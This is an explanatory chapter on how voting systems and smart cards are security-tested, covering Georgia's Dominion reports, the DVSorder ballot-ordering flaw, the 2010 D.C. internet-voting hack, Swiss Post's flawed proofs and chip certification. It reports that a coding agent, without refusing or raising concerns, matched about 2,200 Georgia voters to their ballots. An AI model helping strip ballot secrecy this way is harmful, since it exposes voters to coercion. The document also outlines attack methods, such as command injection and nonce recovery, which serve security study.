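Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE in March 2022. A group of security experts complained in *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (Freedom to Tinker, 2023) that Dominion had shared the sealed report without the court's authorisation.

MITRE disclosed that its team worked from 14 March to 29 April with the sealed report, Georgia's election rules, and 21 Dominion manuals and specifications from 2017 and 2018. The team had no voting equipment and none of the attack code, so it assumed the attacks were valid and asked whether anyone could use them to change the outcome of a Georgia election.

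The team divided the attacks into six scenarios and broke each into steps. It rated each step high, moderate or low for difficulty and for the time required, then considered how likely officials were to detect the attack and how many votes it could affect. For the attack through the county's central computer, for instance, the team rated obtaining the voting software and obtaining equipment to practise on as highly difficult, because an attacker might need an insider or an intruder to get either. The team judged all six scenarios "operationally infeasible".

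MITRE's best argument is about scale. Five of the six scenarios affect one device at a time, and MITRE assumed that a touchscreen prints about 225 ballots. To switch 12,500 votes, an attacker would have to change every vote on at least 56 machines, or more than 550 machines if they changed only one vote in ten to attract less attention. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could steal a statewide race one touchscreen at a time. The argument is weaker for city or county contests, where a few dozen votes may be enough, and it doesn't apply to the attack through the central computer, which MITRE agreed could affect a whole county.

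MITRE also relied on audits. Five scenarios changed only the QR code, so an audit of the printed text could expose them. But Georgia required such an audit for only one contest every two years, as Halderman and Springall had pointed out, and MITRE itself recommended making audits standard practice. MITRE said it didn't have enough information to judge an attack that changes both the code and the text, so its verdict of infeasibility doesn't cover the one kind of vote-changing that no audit can detect.

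The verdict depends most on MITRE's assumption, stated in a footnote to the summary, of "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. An appendix lists nine compensating controls that the team assumed were in place, including locks and seals, a documented chain of custody, secure transport, testing before and after the election, and no connection to outside networks. MITRE adapted the list from CISA's advisory of June 2022, so it presumably drew up this version after finishing its analysis in April. CISA had advised states to ensure that these measures were in place. MITRE assumed that Georgia had done so, and cited the laws, regulations and manuals that require them, but it did not check whether officials were following those rules.

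More than 25 experts wrote to MITRE's chief executive in June 2023 to ask him to retract the report. MITRE doesn't appear to have answered them in public. Halderman argued that the report's assumption about access was known to be false, that its verdict contradicted CISA's advice, and that it would encourage states to put off repairs.

While Halderman and Springall's report was still under seal, Dominion's chief executive said in a statement carried by AllOnGeorgia that a security assessment should always cover every safeguard, procedural as well as technical, and that the review for the lawsuit had not. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office made a similar point in AccessWDUN's *MITRE determines Georgia's elections are secure*, saying that bad actors with "full and unfettered access to any system" can manipulate it. Sequoia had said much the same in California. The point is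 fair, and it is a good reason to test the safeguards, which neither examination did.

MITRE called tampering with the machines technically possible, and concluded that the security of Dominion's software "relies on operational protocols". Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, went much further and credited MITRE with a claim it had not made. "This report says it all: voting machines do not flip votes", he said in Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023).

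### Two different questions

The terms of the two examinations compare as follows.

| Term | Halderman and Springall | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker who reaches the equipment change votes? | Could these attacks change an election's outcome if Georgia's controls work? |
| Attacker | Voters, insiders and intruders, including foreign governments | Anyone, but facing strict and effective access controls |
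| Information and equipment | One touchscreen, one scanner, poll workers' cards and passwords | The sealed report, 21 manuals and specifications, election rules |
| Moves | Attacks on hardware, software and cards in a laboratory | None; ratings based on documents |
| Time | About 12 person-weeks | Under seven weeks |
| Criterion | A working demonstration | Enough altered votes to change a result without detection |
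| Publication | Released by the court in June 2023 | Released by the court in June 2023 |

Both answers can be correct. The machine may be easy to subvert for anyone with access to it, but access may be hard to get. Halderman and Springall did not measure how hard, so their result doesn't show how likely an attack on a real election is. MITRE's result is conditional, so a reader who wants to know whether Georgia's elections are secure also has to know how often the condition holds.

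Even rare failures of physical security can matter. Suppose each of Georgia's 159 counties has a 99% chance of keeping unauthorised people away from its equipment for a few years, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is $0.99^{159}$, or about 20%.

### The copying in Coffee County

One county had already failed to keep outsiders away from its voting system more than a year before MITRE began its work. After the 2020 election, officials in Coffee County, in the rural south of Georgia, let technicians hired by allies of Donald Trump copy the state's election software, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*. In an expert declaration for the lawsuit, Skoglund (2022) reported that they took complete copies of software and data from the central server, the ImageCast X,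 a central scanner and the media that program the precinct scanners. At least ten people from at least seven organisations received the copies between January and June 2021. The county's election director also gave two visitors more than 13 hours with the system over two days in January.

The county did not store the equipment securely the rest of the time either. In a memo quoted by Halderman, the next election director wrote that the county had kept it in a room with an unlocked outside door, a leaking roof and walls that let in sunlight.

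MITRE had rated both the software and the practice equipment as hard to obtain without an insider or an intruder. In Coffee County, an insider provided access to both. Since Georgia used the same software statewide, a copy from one county would help someone develop an attack on any county.

Despite the breach, nobody has found evidence that anyone changed a vote. Someone with a copy of the software would still face the difficult task of getting malicious code into another county's machines, and the same limit applied to the Indian machine that left a warehouse in Mumbai. But the visitors to Coffee County had enough time with its system to develop an attack and probably to carry one out there, if they had wanted to. Halderman also reports related breaches in Michigan and Colorado.

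MITRE may not have known about the breach in the spring of 2022, because it came to light through the lawsuit. Raffensperger had less excuse, because he cited MITRE's report in June 2023, six months after Skoglund's declaration in a case where Raffensperger was the defendant.

He also announced that Georgia would not install Dominion's corrected software until after the 2024 presidential election. In the meantime, the state planned "health checks" to confirm that nobody had changed the existing software. Halderman objected that the check relies on the running software to report on itself, so malicious software could give the expected answer, and an honest pass would only confirm that the machine still had its known flaws. The blogger cybersect, who reviewed the unsealed report in *explainer dominion vulns reported*, found a pressing need for repairs but thought that leaving the flaws in place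 would not be immediately catastrophic. That seems about right. An attacker would still have needed access to many machines or to a county's central computer, but the state had no good reason to be confident that nobody could get that access.

### A secrecy flaw that became cheap to exploit

The two reports also disagreed about ballot secrecy. Halderman and Springall had found that Georgia's precinct scanners stored images of the ballots in the order people cast them. A dishonest election worker who copied a scanner's memory card could therefore work out how individuals had voted. MITRE answered that this was "not operationally possible in most precincts" because the worker would have to smuggle the data out and know when everyone had voted. Voters sign in at several desks, don't scan their ballots in the order they signed in, and may have more than one scanner to choose from.

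In October 2022, three months after the date on MITRE's report, Halderman and several colleagues described a related flaw, called DVSorder, that an attacker could exploit without a memory card. Dominion's scanners label each electronic ballot record with a number that looks random, and many places release the records to anyone who asks. But the scanners generate the numbers with a weak formula, which anyone can reverse to put the records back in the order people voted. Brazil's machine and Hart's had similar flaws. Halderman and his co-authors observed that finding or exploiting such flaws had typically required proprietary software or inside access, while this one required only public information.

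Dominion fixed the flaw in the same update that addressed the touchscreens, but Georgia didn't install it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that state officials mostly dismissed the problem as too convoluted to exploit.

A mathematician who had no background in security and had never been to Georgia exploited the flaw. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Springer, 2026) describes how he paid $20 for access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, runs them and corrects them until they work. He gave it the 2022 paper and asked whether the method would work in Georgia. Then he supplied public records from the May 2026 primary: the lists of early voters, which give names and dates, and the ballot records, which give votes without names. The agent never refused or raised concerns, and within a few hours it had recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots in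 114 of the 139 counties he examined, or 98.9% of the in-person ballots in those 114 counties.

The agent used the order of the ballots to work out the day each was cast, then grouped ballots and voters by day, precinct, party and type of ballot. If only one Democrat from a precinct voted early on a given day, her ballot could be identified. This identified about 1% of the early in-person voters. To separate people who shared a group, Springer obtained the scanners' logs and the sign-in records for two places. In Heard County, one of the smallest in the state, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters to a particular ballot and the rest to within a single swap. It did about as well with 1,860 voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting centre in Cherokee County. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that he had identified the votes of more than 2,200 people "with fair certainty".

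A reader commenting on Springer's post objected that Springer cannot know whether the matches are right without exposing the voters. If one person signs in and leaves without voting, every later match could be off by one. This is a good objection, and it partly overlaps with MITRE's. It is weaker for the voters whom the files identify outright, since only one ballot fits each of them. A primary also allows a partial check on the other matches, because each voter's party and precinct must agree with those on the ballot, and a sequence that had slipped by one would soon produce mismatches. Springer could measure the error rate if some voters volunteered how they had voted. Until then, 2,200 is an estimate, and some of the matches are probably wrong.

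Even so, the state's verdict had become much harder to defend. The flaw and the published method had not changed since 2022, but turning such a paper into working code had become much cheaper. Springer thinks this would once have taken a trained programmer weeks to months. At the $125 an hour that Schneier assumed in 1998, four weeks of work would cost $20,000. Springer spent $20 and a few hours of his own time.

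Some of MITRE's ratings could become outdated in the same way. It rated adding malicious functions to the voting software as highly difficult, which it defined as requiring a well-coordinated team of exceptionally skilled people. Coding agents may have made this easier, though reordering public records doesn't show that they can rewrite a voting machine's software. A judgement that attackers can't reach the equipment may stay true for as long as officials guard it, because coding agents don't help anyone get through a locked door. But a judgement that an attack takes too much skill or work holds only for the tools available at the time. Assessors could allow for this by stating how much work an attack would take, for example a month for one good programmer using 2022 tools, so that later readers could revise the estimate.

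### Georgia's response and the 2026 election

In July 2026 the secretary of state's office told counties to remove some of the public data that Springer had used. It later told them to forward requests for certain records so it could black out the revealing details, and it began working with a vendor to scramble the order of ballot records before release, according to CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say*. Sterling said that Springer's matching still involved a fair amount of guessing and that the new instructions should make it impossible. He also argued that mail ballots would be easier for anyone who wanted to buy or coerce votes. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia leaders consider potential overhaul of state voting systems* reported that by 1 October the office was saying its changes had fully resolved the issue.

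Withholding the records should stop outsiders from repeating the demonstration on later elections, if every county complies, but people already have the files from the May primary. Withholding them also doesn't protect voters from officials and contractors who handle the original records, as Marilyn Marks of the Coalition for Good Governance, a campaign group, pointed out. And it keeps outsiders from using the records to check results for themselves.

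Installing the corrected software would have removed the flaw itself. Officials had estimated that the simplest update would cost $15 million, mostly for technicians to visit tens of thousands of machines, but the legislature never provided the money. In August the State Election Board, which makes the state's election rules, rejected a rule that would have required the update. On 28 September it voted 3–2 to urge an update instead. Raffensperger's office replied that the request came too late and that the update lacked at least $30 million in funding, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia election board urges voting software update over privacy*.

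County officials agreed about the timing. One election director told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she didn't think an update before November was feasible (*State Election Board pressures secretary of state to update voting machines*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Georgia voting flaw raises ballot secrecy concerns weeks before midterm elections*, the election-security expert Ben Adida warned the board that changing the software days before a major election could cause bigger problems. They were probably right by then, but the corrected version had been available since March 2023. The board also considered a Republican proposal to have poll workers shuffle the paper ballots before scanning them, but adjourned without a vote.

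Georgia therefore held the November election on the old software. A statewide audit afterwards found discrepancies in 204 of 4.2 million ballots, about one in 20,000, and confirmed every outcome, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). Only 14 of the 204 came from touchscreen ballots. If the auditors read the printed text, this is good evidence that nobody altered the QR codes on any significant scale. The audit can't rule out the attack that changes the text as well, and it didn't test whether votes stayed secret.

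On 13 November three plaintiffs sued to stop the ballot records from spreading further. Their complaint concerns VotingWorks, an organisation that receives the records from counties to help Georgia conduct its risk-limiting audit. In Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), the plaintiffs say they believe VotingWorks may already hold a substantial collection of records traceable to voters. If they are right, the state's restrictions have kept the records from the public while copies continue to accumulate elsewhere.

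The election was the last to use this equipment. Georgia's legislature has banned QR codes for the official count from January 2027, and a committee must recommend a new system by the end of that month, in time for the 2028 elections. If that schedule holds, the state will retire its scanners without having installed the repair statewide.

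## Public attacks on internet voting in Washington and Switzerland

Officials in India and Georgia could argue that guards and locks keep attackers away from their voting machines. An internet voting server can't be protected this way because voters must be able to reach it from anywhere, which means attackers can too. That access makes a public test easy to arrange, since the owner can put a copy of the server online and invite anyone to attack it. Washington, D.C. did so in 2010 and Switzerland in 2019. In Washington, one small team took over the system within two days. In Switzerland, more than 3,000 people signed up and nobody broke in, but three researchers who read the published code found that a dishonest operator could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

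### Washington's mock election

The District of Columbia's Board of Elections and Ethics wanted to let overseas and military voters return their ballots through a website in the November 2010 election. Each voter would get a letter with a 16-character PIN, download a PDF ballot, mark it and upload it. The server would encrypt the ballots. After the election, officials would move them to a computer with no network connection, decrypt them and print them for counting.

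Before accepting real votes, the board held a mock election and let anyone attack it. Testers had unusually generous access. The board had developed the software as open source with a non-profit foundation, and it published a diagram of the network with the server models and internet addresses. But it confirmed the start date, 28 September, only three days ahead, and planned to end the test three days before real voting began, which left almost no time to repair anything. It was also vague about whether testers had legal protection, which may have put some people off.

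*Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how a team that Halderman put together at the University of Michigan found a way in after a few hours of reading the code. The server renamed each uploaded ballot but kept the ending of the voter's file name, normally ".pdf", and then put the whole new name into a command for the operating system. The programmers had enclosed the name in double quotation marks, which, unlike single ones, don't stop the system from running a command hidden inside. Halderman's *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot* gives the example of a ballot called `ballot.$(sleep 10)pdf`, which made the server pause for ten seconds. Other hidden commands could do almost anything the voting software could do.

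Within 48 hours of the launch, the team had nearly complete control of the server. They replaced every ballot already on it with a forged one and set the server to do the same to later ballots. They couldn't decrypt the old ballots, but they could encrypt forged ones because the encryption key was on the server. Ballot secrecy also failed because the server had left unencrypted copies of the ballots in a temporary folder, and the team could use the server's logs to match them to voters.

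The same folder contained a 937-page file that someone had apparently used to test the upload page. It held the letters to all the registered voters, including their PINs for the real election, which was due to start within days. Anyone who found the file could have voted in their names, and the board had no time to post new PINs.

The team also found a second route, through a device on the network that still had the factory password given in its online manual. They used the device to capture the passwords of the switches and routers. Officials later said that this equipment was not meant to be part of the trial, but they planned to install it in the core of the city's network, where it would have carried real votes. While reading the device's logs, the team noticed attackers from Iran, New Jersey, India and China trying to guess passwords, and blocked them. The attackers probably did not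 know that they had found a voting system.

### The fight song

The team did not tell officials that it had broken in. It edited the logs to hide its tracks, then made the page that thanks people for voting play the University of Michigan fight song after a few seconds. It wanted to see whether officials would notice the intrusion, so the trial also tested a compensating control that India's challenge and both examinations in Georgia had left untested.

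The attack came through encrypted traffic, which Washington's election board had not set up its intrusion detection equipment to read. The song that the Michigan team had added to the site played for successful voters for about 36 hours, until somebody on a mailing list asked what it was and somebody else recognised it. The officials then stopped the test, citing "usability issues". The two cameras in the server room had no password, and the Michigan team was watching through them for signs that the staff were worried.

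The board decided not to accept votes through the system. Overseas voters could still download a ballot, but had to return it by post.

### If nobody had turned up

Wolchok and colleagues controlled the server, so they could read a record of what other testers had tried. They found only a handful of attempts, all simple and unsuccessful. In *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack*, Halderman (2010) said that, as far as he knew, his was the only team seriously testing the security.

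If his team had not taken part, the test would have ended with a few failed attacks. The officials could have truthfully reported that they had published the code and invited anyone to attack the system, and that nobody had broken in. They would have opened the same system to real voters three days later.

The board could have learned from the server's records how little a test without findings meant. Suppose that, before the test, a skilled team had a 50% chance of taking part and would almost certainly find any serious flaw. The detection probability $d$ is then about 0.5, and a test without findings lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to about 0.33. But if an official checked the records and saw only a few crude attempts, they would know that no skilled team had taken part. For them, $d$ would be close to zero and the probability of a flaw would stay near 0.5. An owner who wants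 to cite a failed public attack should therefore publish what the attackers tried.

Some observers thought the published code had given the team an unrealistic advantage, much as the makers had complained in California. The team replied that a real attacker could buy, extort or steal the code, which researchers can't do in a test. The advantage was probably small anyway, because someone without the code could have found the flaw by uploading files with odd names.

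A fairer objection is that the board could have repaired this flaw by changing a few quotation marks. Halderman agreed that it was easy to fix but was confident that he would have found another way in. The factory password gives his claim some support.

### The Swiss terms

Fifteen Swiss cantons had taken part in trials of internet voting since 2004. The version of Swiss Post's system then in use was approved for up to half of a canton's voters. To offer internet voting to all of them, Swiss Post needed a system with what federal rules call complete verifiability, which means that voters and auditors can detect manipulation as long as at least one server-side component is honest. The rules also required Swiss Post to publish the source code, and in 2017 the federal government and the cantons added a public intrusion test. Swiss Post submitted a system from the software company Scytl.

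The test ran for four weeks, from 25 February to 24 March 2019. Anyone in the world could register, even anonymously, by accepting a code of conduct that promised immunity from prosecution to people who kept to it. Participants attacked a replica identical to the live system, except that Swiss Post had switched off a feature that blocks suspicious addresses. Swiss Post offered between 100 and 50,000 francs for each relevant finding, up to 150,000 francs in total. SCRT, a security company working for the federal government and the cantons, sorted the reports.

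The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Test public d'intrusion* (2019) explains why the organisers excluded several kinds of attack. Flooding the server with traffic would have stopped other people's tests, and voters who can't reach the server can vote by post. Attacking voters' own computers is illegal, and the organisers could not have told a real attack from a simulated one. Tricking voters or staff with false messages would have been unrealistic because both groups knew about the test. The cantons' machines for preparing the election and decrypting the votes were not connected to any network, so a remote attacker could hardly test them. According to the Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, participants could still earn money by making the system show a voter "yes" while recording "no".

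These are mostly good reasons to test those routes some other way, but they don't show that the routes are safe. On the opening day, the Chancellery acknowledged that a public intrusion test cannot prove that electronic voting is secure. The owners of most of the systems in earlier sections were unwilling to concede that much.

The conditions on the source code were harder to justify. Swiss Post released the code on 7 February so participants could prepare. People who obtained it officially had to promise not to publish any vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it. Someone who reported a flaw on the first day of the test could not have published it until at least 11 April, well after the test ended, and each further message about it would have restarted the 45 days. A federal ordinance gave everyone the right to examine and run the code and to publish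 studies of it. Critics said Swiss Post's conditions broke that rule, and that the code was hard to read and poorly documented. The Chancellery asked Swiss Post to revise its conditions.

### Three thousand participants

According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), 3,186 people from 137 countries had registered by the end. Of these, 1,090 people or teams had logged on to the test platform, and 822 had asked for the cards needed to cast test votes. Eighty people sent in 173 reports. SCRT accepted 16 of these as departures from good security practice, and Swiss Post paid a total of 2,000 francs for them. Nobody got into the system, changed a vote or found out how anyone had voted.

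Swiss Post's press release *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) announced that "around 3,200 international IT experts" had carried out targeted attacks. That is the number of people who registered, and two-thirds of them never logged on. The Chancellery also thought that some participants were probably interested citizens rather than experts. Eighty people, or 2.5% of those who registered, found something they thought worth reporting.

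### What a proof of shuffling should guarantee

A much more serious result came on 12 March, while the test was still running. *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that one of the system's central proofs was unsound.

In a paper election, officials can shake the ballot box so that nobody knows whose ballot is whose. The Swiss system does this with a series of servers. Each server shuffles the list of encrypted votes and encrypts them again, so that nobody can match the new list to the old one. But since nobody can see what happens inside a server, a dishonest one could slip in different votes. Each server must therefore produce a mathematical proof that the votes it passes on are the ones it received. Insiders should not be able to make a false proof that passes the check, even if the people who run the servers, hold the keys and write the software all work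 together.

The proof relies on commitments. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: the server fixes a number without revealing it, and later can't pretend to have fixed a different one. In simplified form, a server commits to a number $a$ by choosing a random number $r$ and publishing $H^rG^a$, where $H$ and $G$ are fixed and public. This is safe only if nobody knows which power of $H$ gives $G$. Suppose the server does know it, so that it has a number $e$ with $G=H^e$. The commitment is then just

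$$H^rG^a=H^{r+ea}$$

and the server can claim to have committed to any other number $b$ by replacing $r$ with $r+e(a-b)$. If $e=3$, $r=10$ and $a=5$, the exponent is 25. The server can later say that $a$ was 7 and $r$ was 4, because $4+3\times7$ is also 25. It has swapped the contents of the envelope without breaking the seal.

In the Swiss code, each server created these public numbers by choosing secret exponents and raising a base number to them. Each server therefore had exponents it was not supposed to have access to, and the system relied on it to discard them. An auditor could not check that it had done so. The usual remedy is to derive the numbers by a public procedure that anyone can repeat and that uses no secret exponents.

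Lewis and colleagues described two ways to exploit this and published forged proofs that passed the system's own check. In the first, the first server can change a vote if it learns the random numbers that the voter's device used, for instance through malicious software on the device. In the second, the last server doesn't need these numbers, but the election must use certain settings and let voters choose several candidates. These conditions limit the attacks, but the system was supposed to withstand a dishonest server together with infected voters' devices, so even the first method refuted the claim of complete verifiability.

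Scytl had a formal proof that its system was secure. The researchers saw no reason to think the proof contained a mistake, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound, much as the proof for seL4 left out timing.

### The decryption proof and the voters' codes

The researchers published their second finding on 25 March, the day after the test closed. *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) examines decryption. After shuffling the votes, each server partly decrypts them and must prove that it did so correctly.

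In the textbook version of such a proof, the server first sends its claim, and the checker replies with a random challenge that a dishonest server couldn't have prepared for. To avoid this exchange of messages, the server can compute the challenge itself by feeding its claim into a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number. This is safe only if the server hashes the whole claim. The Swiss code left part of the encrypted vote out of the hash, so a dishonest server could compute the challenge first and then choose the missing part to suit it.

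The flaw allowed a server to turn selected votes into nonsense that nobody would count. This flaw was less dangerous than the one in the shuffle, because the server again needed information from the voters' devices and the spoiled votes would have been visible. But the official check would still have passed, and anyone who trusted it would have had no good explanation for the invalid votes.

A related mistake affected the system that four cantons had been using since 2016. Its voters receive a paper sheet with a secret code for each possible answer. After voting, they get a code back, and a match with the code for their choice is meant to show that the server recorded the right vote. In a later paper with the same title, Haines, Lewis and colleagues showed that malicious software on a voter's device could submit a meaningless vote and still get the right code back. Swiss Post withdrew the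 system from the votes of 19 May. It ruled out past manipulation, saying that officials would have noticed invalid votes when they decrypted them. No version of the system was available for the federal elections in October either.

### Why thousands missed what a few people found

The three researchers had not enrolled with Swiss Post. They downloaded the code from an unofficial copy and asked people with official access to confirm that it was genuine. They had never looked at this code before, and found both flaws in a few weeks of part-time work.

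The participants in the intrusion test could also have requested the code, but they missed the flaws because they were attacking the website from outside, and the flaws matter only to someone who already controls a server. From outside, a sound proof and an unsound one look the same, so $d$ was practically zero for these flaws.

Swiss Post first responded that the error in the shuffle did not in itself make it possible to infiltrate the system. This was true, but it did not address complete verifiability, which was supposed to catch a dishonest operator or an intruder who had already got in, and was the main reason for letting every voter use the new system. The intrusion test supported the separate claim that outsiders would have difficulty getting in.

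The Chancellery ruled that the flaws fell outside the test because nobody had found them by attacking the running system, but it then concluded that they were the most useful reports it had received. By the end of March, people reading the code had submitted 84 findings, of which Swiss Post accepted 28, three of them critical. The intrusion test had produced twice as many reports but no critical findings. The prize money was for attacks on the running system, and the Chancellery recommended looking into rewards for people who study the code.

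Two other experts, Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern, independently found the flaw in the shuffle. Three separate groups found it within weeks, so it was probably not very hard to find for people who knew the field, and a review by such people would have had a high $d$ for it. However, Lewis and colleagues had examined only one critical part of a complex system, so their work provides little evidence about the rest.

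The intrusion test probably helped indirectly. The Chancellery thought it very likely that the publicity had led more people to read the code. But the weaknesses were discovered mainly because a rule required Swiss Post to publish the code. Haines and colleagues pointed out that many other countries buy systems from the same company without publishing their code. They also found one of the weaknesses in a system used in a state election in New South Wales.

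### The reformed system

The Swiss Federal Chancellery commissioned outside experts to review the system already in use. The Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists three reports, including one by Haenni and two colleagues. Its *Restructuration et reprise des essais* (2020) contains a steering committee's November 2020 plan for restructuring and resuming the trials. A new federal ordinance on electronic voting followed in May 2022.

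Swiss Post now publishes the essential components of its system, and the federal government appoints independent experts to check whether the system meets the legal requirements. One of these examinations, SCRT's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (2022), praised Swiss Post's transparency and recommended improvements that would take moderate effort. Swiss Post (2022) said that after the first evaluation report it had improved the system, which the experts were analysing again.

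Swiss Post also runs a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported flaws, which covers the source code and the cryptography. It pays up to 50,000 francs for a critical vulnerability and up to 250,000 francs for manipulating the electronic ballot without detection, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024). This corrects the worst feature of the 2019 terms, because people who read the code can now earn as much as people who attack the server.

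Few of the reports submitted are useful. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) counts 103 reports in three months. Swiss Post and its partner rejected 84, were still reviewing 14 and accepted five, all about the source code, for which they paid 4,500 euros. None concerned the cryptography. The cryptography may now be sound, or few people with the right training may have been looking. The 103 reports can't settle this, because they don't show how many cryptographers read the proofs.

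The regular intrusion tests have continued as well. The published figures are as follows.

| Year | Participation | Reports | Outcome | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,186 registered; 1,090 people or teams logged on | 173 | 16 minor findings | 2,000 francs |
| 2024 | 146 "most active" internet addresses | 4 | One finding, of low severity | 4,500 francs |
| 2025 | 2,600 internet addresses | 26 | No vulnerability, by Swiss Post's account | 500 euros |
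| 2026 | 5,479 internet addresses; 20 selected testers with wider access | 85 | Six findings: one high, one medium, four low | About 38,000 francs |

The participation figures are hard to compare because Swiss Post has counted different things. In 2019 it counted people who had registered. In Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024), the most active participants are addresses that made more than 50 attempts at access. One tester may use several addresses, and an automated program may account for many others. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of how thorough a test was. SwissCommunity's *Swiss Post's e-voting system passes another test* (2022) reported about 60,000 attacks by 3,400 participants that year, and Swiss Post's *Hacker test passed* gave about 8,800 for 2025, but this doesn't mean the 2022 test was seven times as thorough.

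The 2025 test produced very little. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) classed 16 of the 26 reports as informative and rejected the other ten. None of the reports concerned the source code.

The test of July 2026 was more productive. Swiss Post (2026) had given 20 selected testers extra ways to examine the system, and it confirmed six findings from all participants. One was of high severity, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). Swiss Post announced that the digital ballot box "remains untouched". Even if that is true, the high-severity flaw had either arrived with a recent change or survived the earlier tests that Swiss Post described as successes. The number of addresses also doubled in 2026, so the totals don't show whether the crowd or the 20 testers accounted for the increase in findings. A list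 of who found what, and with which access, would show this.

Attacks on a copy of Swiss Post's server also can't test the parts of an election that happen elsewhere. In the 2019 system, the printers of the code sheets saw every voter's codes, and auditors had to trust them. The cantons decrypted and counted the votes on their own machines, behind locked doors. If a canton lost its decryption key, or the device holding the key failed, the canton could not count the votes, even without an attack. To find out whether officials could recover from such a loss, a canton would have to rehearse the count with a missing key.

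## Smart-card certification and graded claims of resistance

A thief can take a stolen bank card to a laboratory and attack its chip for months, so the chip's maker can't rely on guards and seals the way election officials in India and Georgia did. Makers instead pay specialist laboratories to attack the chips under fixed terms. A pass supports a graded claim that the product resists attackers up to a stated level of skill and resources.

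### How a chip gets its certificate

These tests follow the Common Criteria, the international scheme in which, as Anderson observed, the vendor pays the laboratory. The vendor first writes a security target, a document that describes the product, what it protects and from whom. The certificate covers only what the security target includes.

The laboratory gets white-box access, including the source code. Its evaluators look for weaknesses in the design, agree with a certification body on which attacks from a shared catalogue to try, and then try them. The catalogue includes rewiring the chip with an ion beam, causing errors with flashes of light, and deducing secrets from the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Testing a new chip takes about three person-months, which is within the range NIST proposed for voting machines.

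The evaluators then write a report that rates the attacks they found. The maker can challenge the ratings, and if they can't agree, the certification body decides. In Germany this is the Federal Office for Information Security, which has a legal duty to issue certificates (BSI, 2025). A public reviewer is a useful check on a laboratory that depends on the maker for its fees, although the reviewer mostly sees what the laboratory chose to do.

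Companies often put their own software on a certified chip and have the combination evaluated. This second evaluation relies on the chip's certificate and is not supposed to repeat the chip's own evaluation. This saves a great deal of money, but a flaw that the first laboratory missed can end up in every passport or bank card built on the chip.

### Adding up the cost of an attack

Somebody with enough time and money could probably break any chip, so evaluators estimate how hard the easiest successful attack is and express the difficulty in points. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the method for the EU's version of the scheme. The points below come from the text that a group of national authorities endorsed in March 2025.

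The method scores an attack twice. The first score covers finding the attack and showing that it works. The second covers repeating it on another copy of the product, assuming that a different attacker has step-by-step instructions from the first attacker.

| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0; under a day 1; under a week 2; under a month 3; longer 5 | 0; 3; 4; 6; 8 |
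| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; experts in several fields 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6; known to only a few individuals 9 | 0; 2; 3; 5; impractical |
| Samples needed | Under 10: 0; under 30: 1; under 100: 2; more: 3 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Equipment | None 0; standard 1; specialized 3; bespoke 5; several bespoke types 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6; 8 |
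| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 | Not allowed |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an expert can invent or adapt one. Equipment costing up to €10,000 normally counts as standard, and anything above €200,000 as bespoke. Special samples are copies of the product with some defences switched off, or with a secret the tester already knows.

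The evaluators add the two scores. A total of 31 or more means the chip resists attackers with high attack potential. A total of 25 to 30 earns a moderate rating, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic and 16 to 20 basic, while anything lower gets no rating. On Common Criteria certificates, the moderate level is labelled AVA_VAN.4 and the high level AVA_VAN.5, according to iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026).

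The laboratory's own access doesn't lower the score. An evaluator may find a flaw by reading secret source code, but the score still includes points for how hard it would be for an outsider to get that code or manage without it. This answers the makers' complaint in California that the testers knew too much, because generous access raises the detection probability $d$, while the points account separately for what a real attacker would lack.

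### EUCLEAK as a worked example

In September 2024, for example, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, published *EUCLEAK*, an attack that extracted secret keys from the YubiKey 5. The YubiKey 5 is a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are to a website, and it contains a security chip made by Infineon.

The device proves its owner's identity by signing a message with a secret number $d$ (unrelated to the detection probability). For each signature the chip picks a new random number $k$ and computes

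$$s=k^{-1}(h+rd) \bmod N$$

where $h$ comes from the message and $r$, $s$ and $N$ are all available to the attacker. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can rearrange this to get the secret:

$$d=r^{-1}(ks-h) \bmod N$$

To compute $k^{-1}$, the chip used a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps took slightly different times for different numbers. Roche measured these differences with an electromagnetic probe held just above the chip. Infineon had tried to protect $k$ by first multiplying it by a random number, so that the timings would reveal only the product. But that number was just 32 bits long, so a computer could search all of its roughly four billion possible values.

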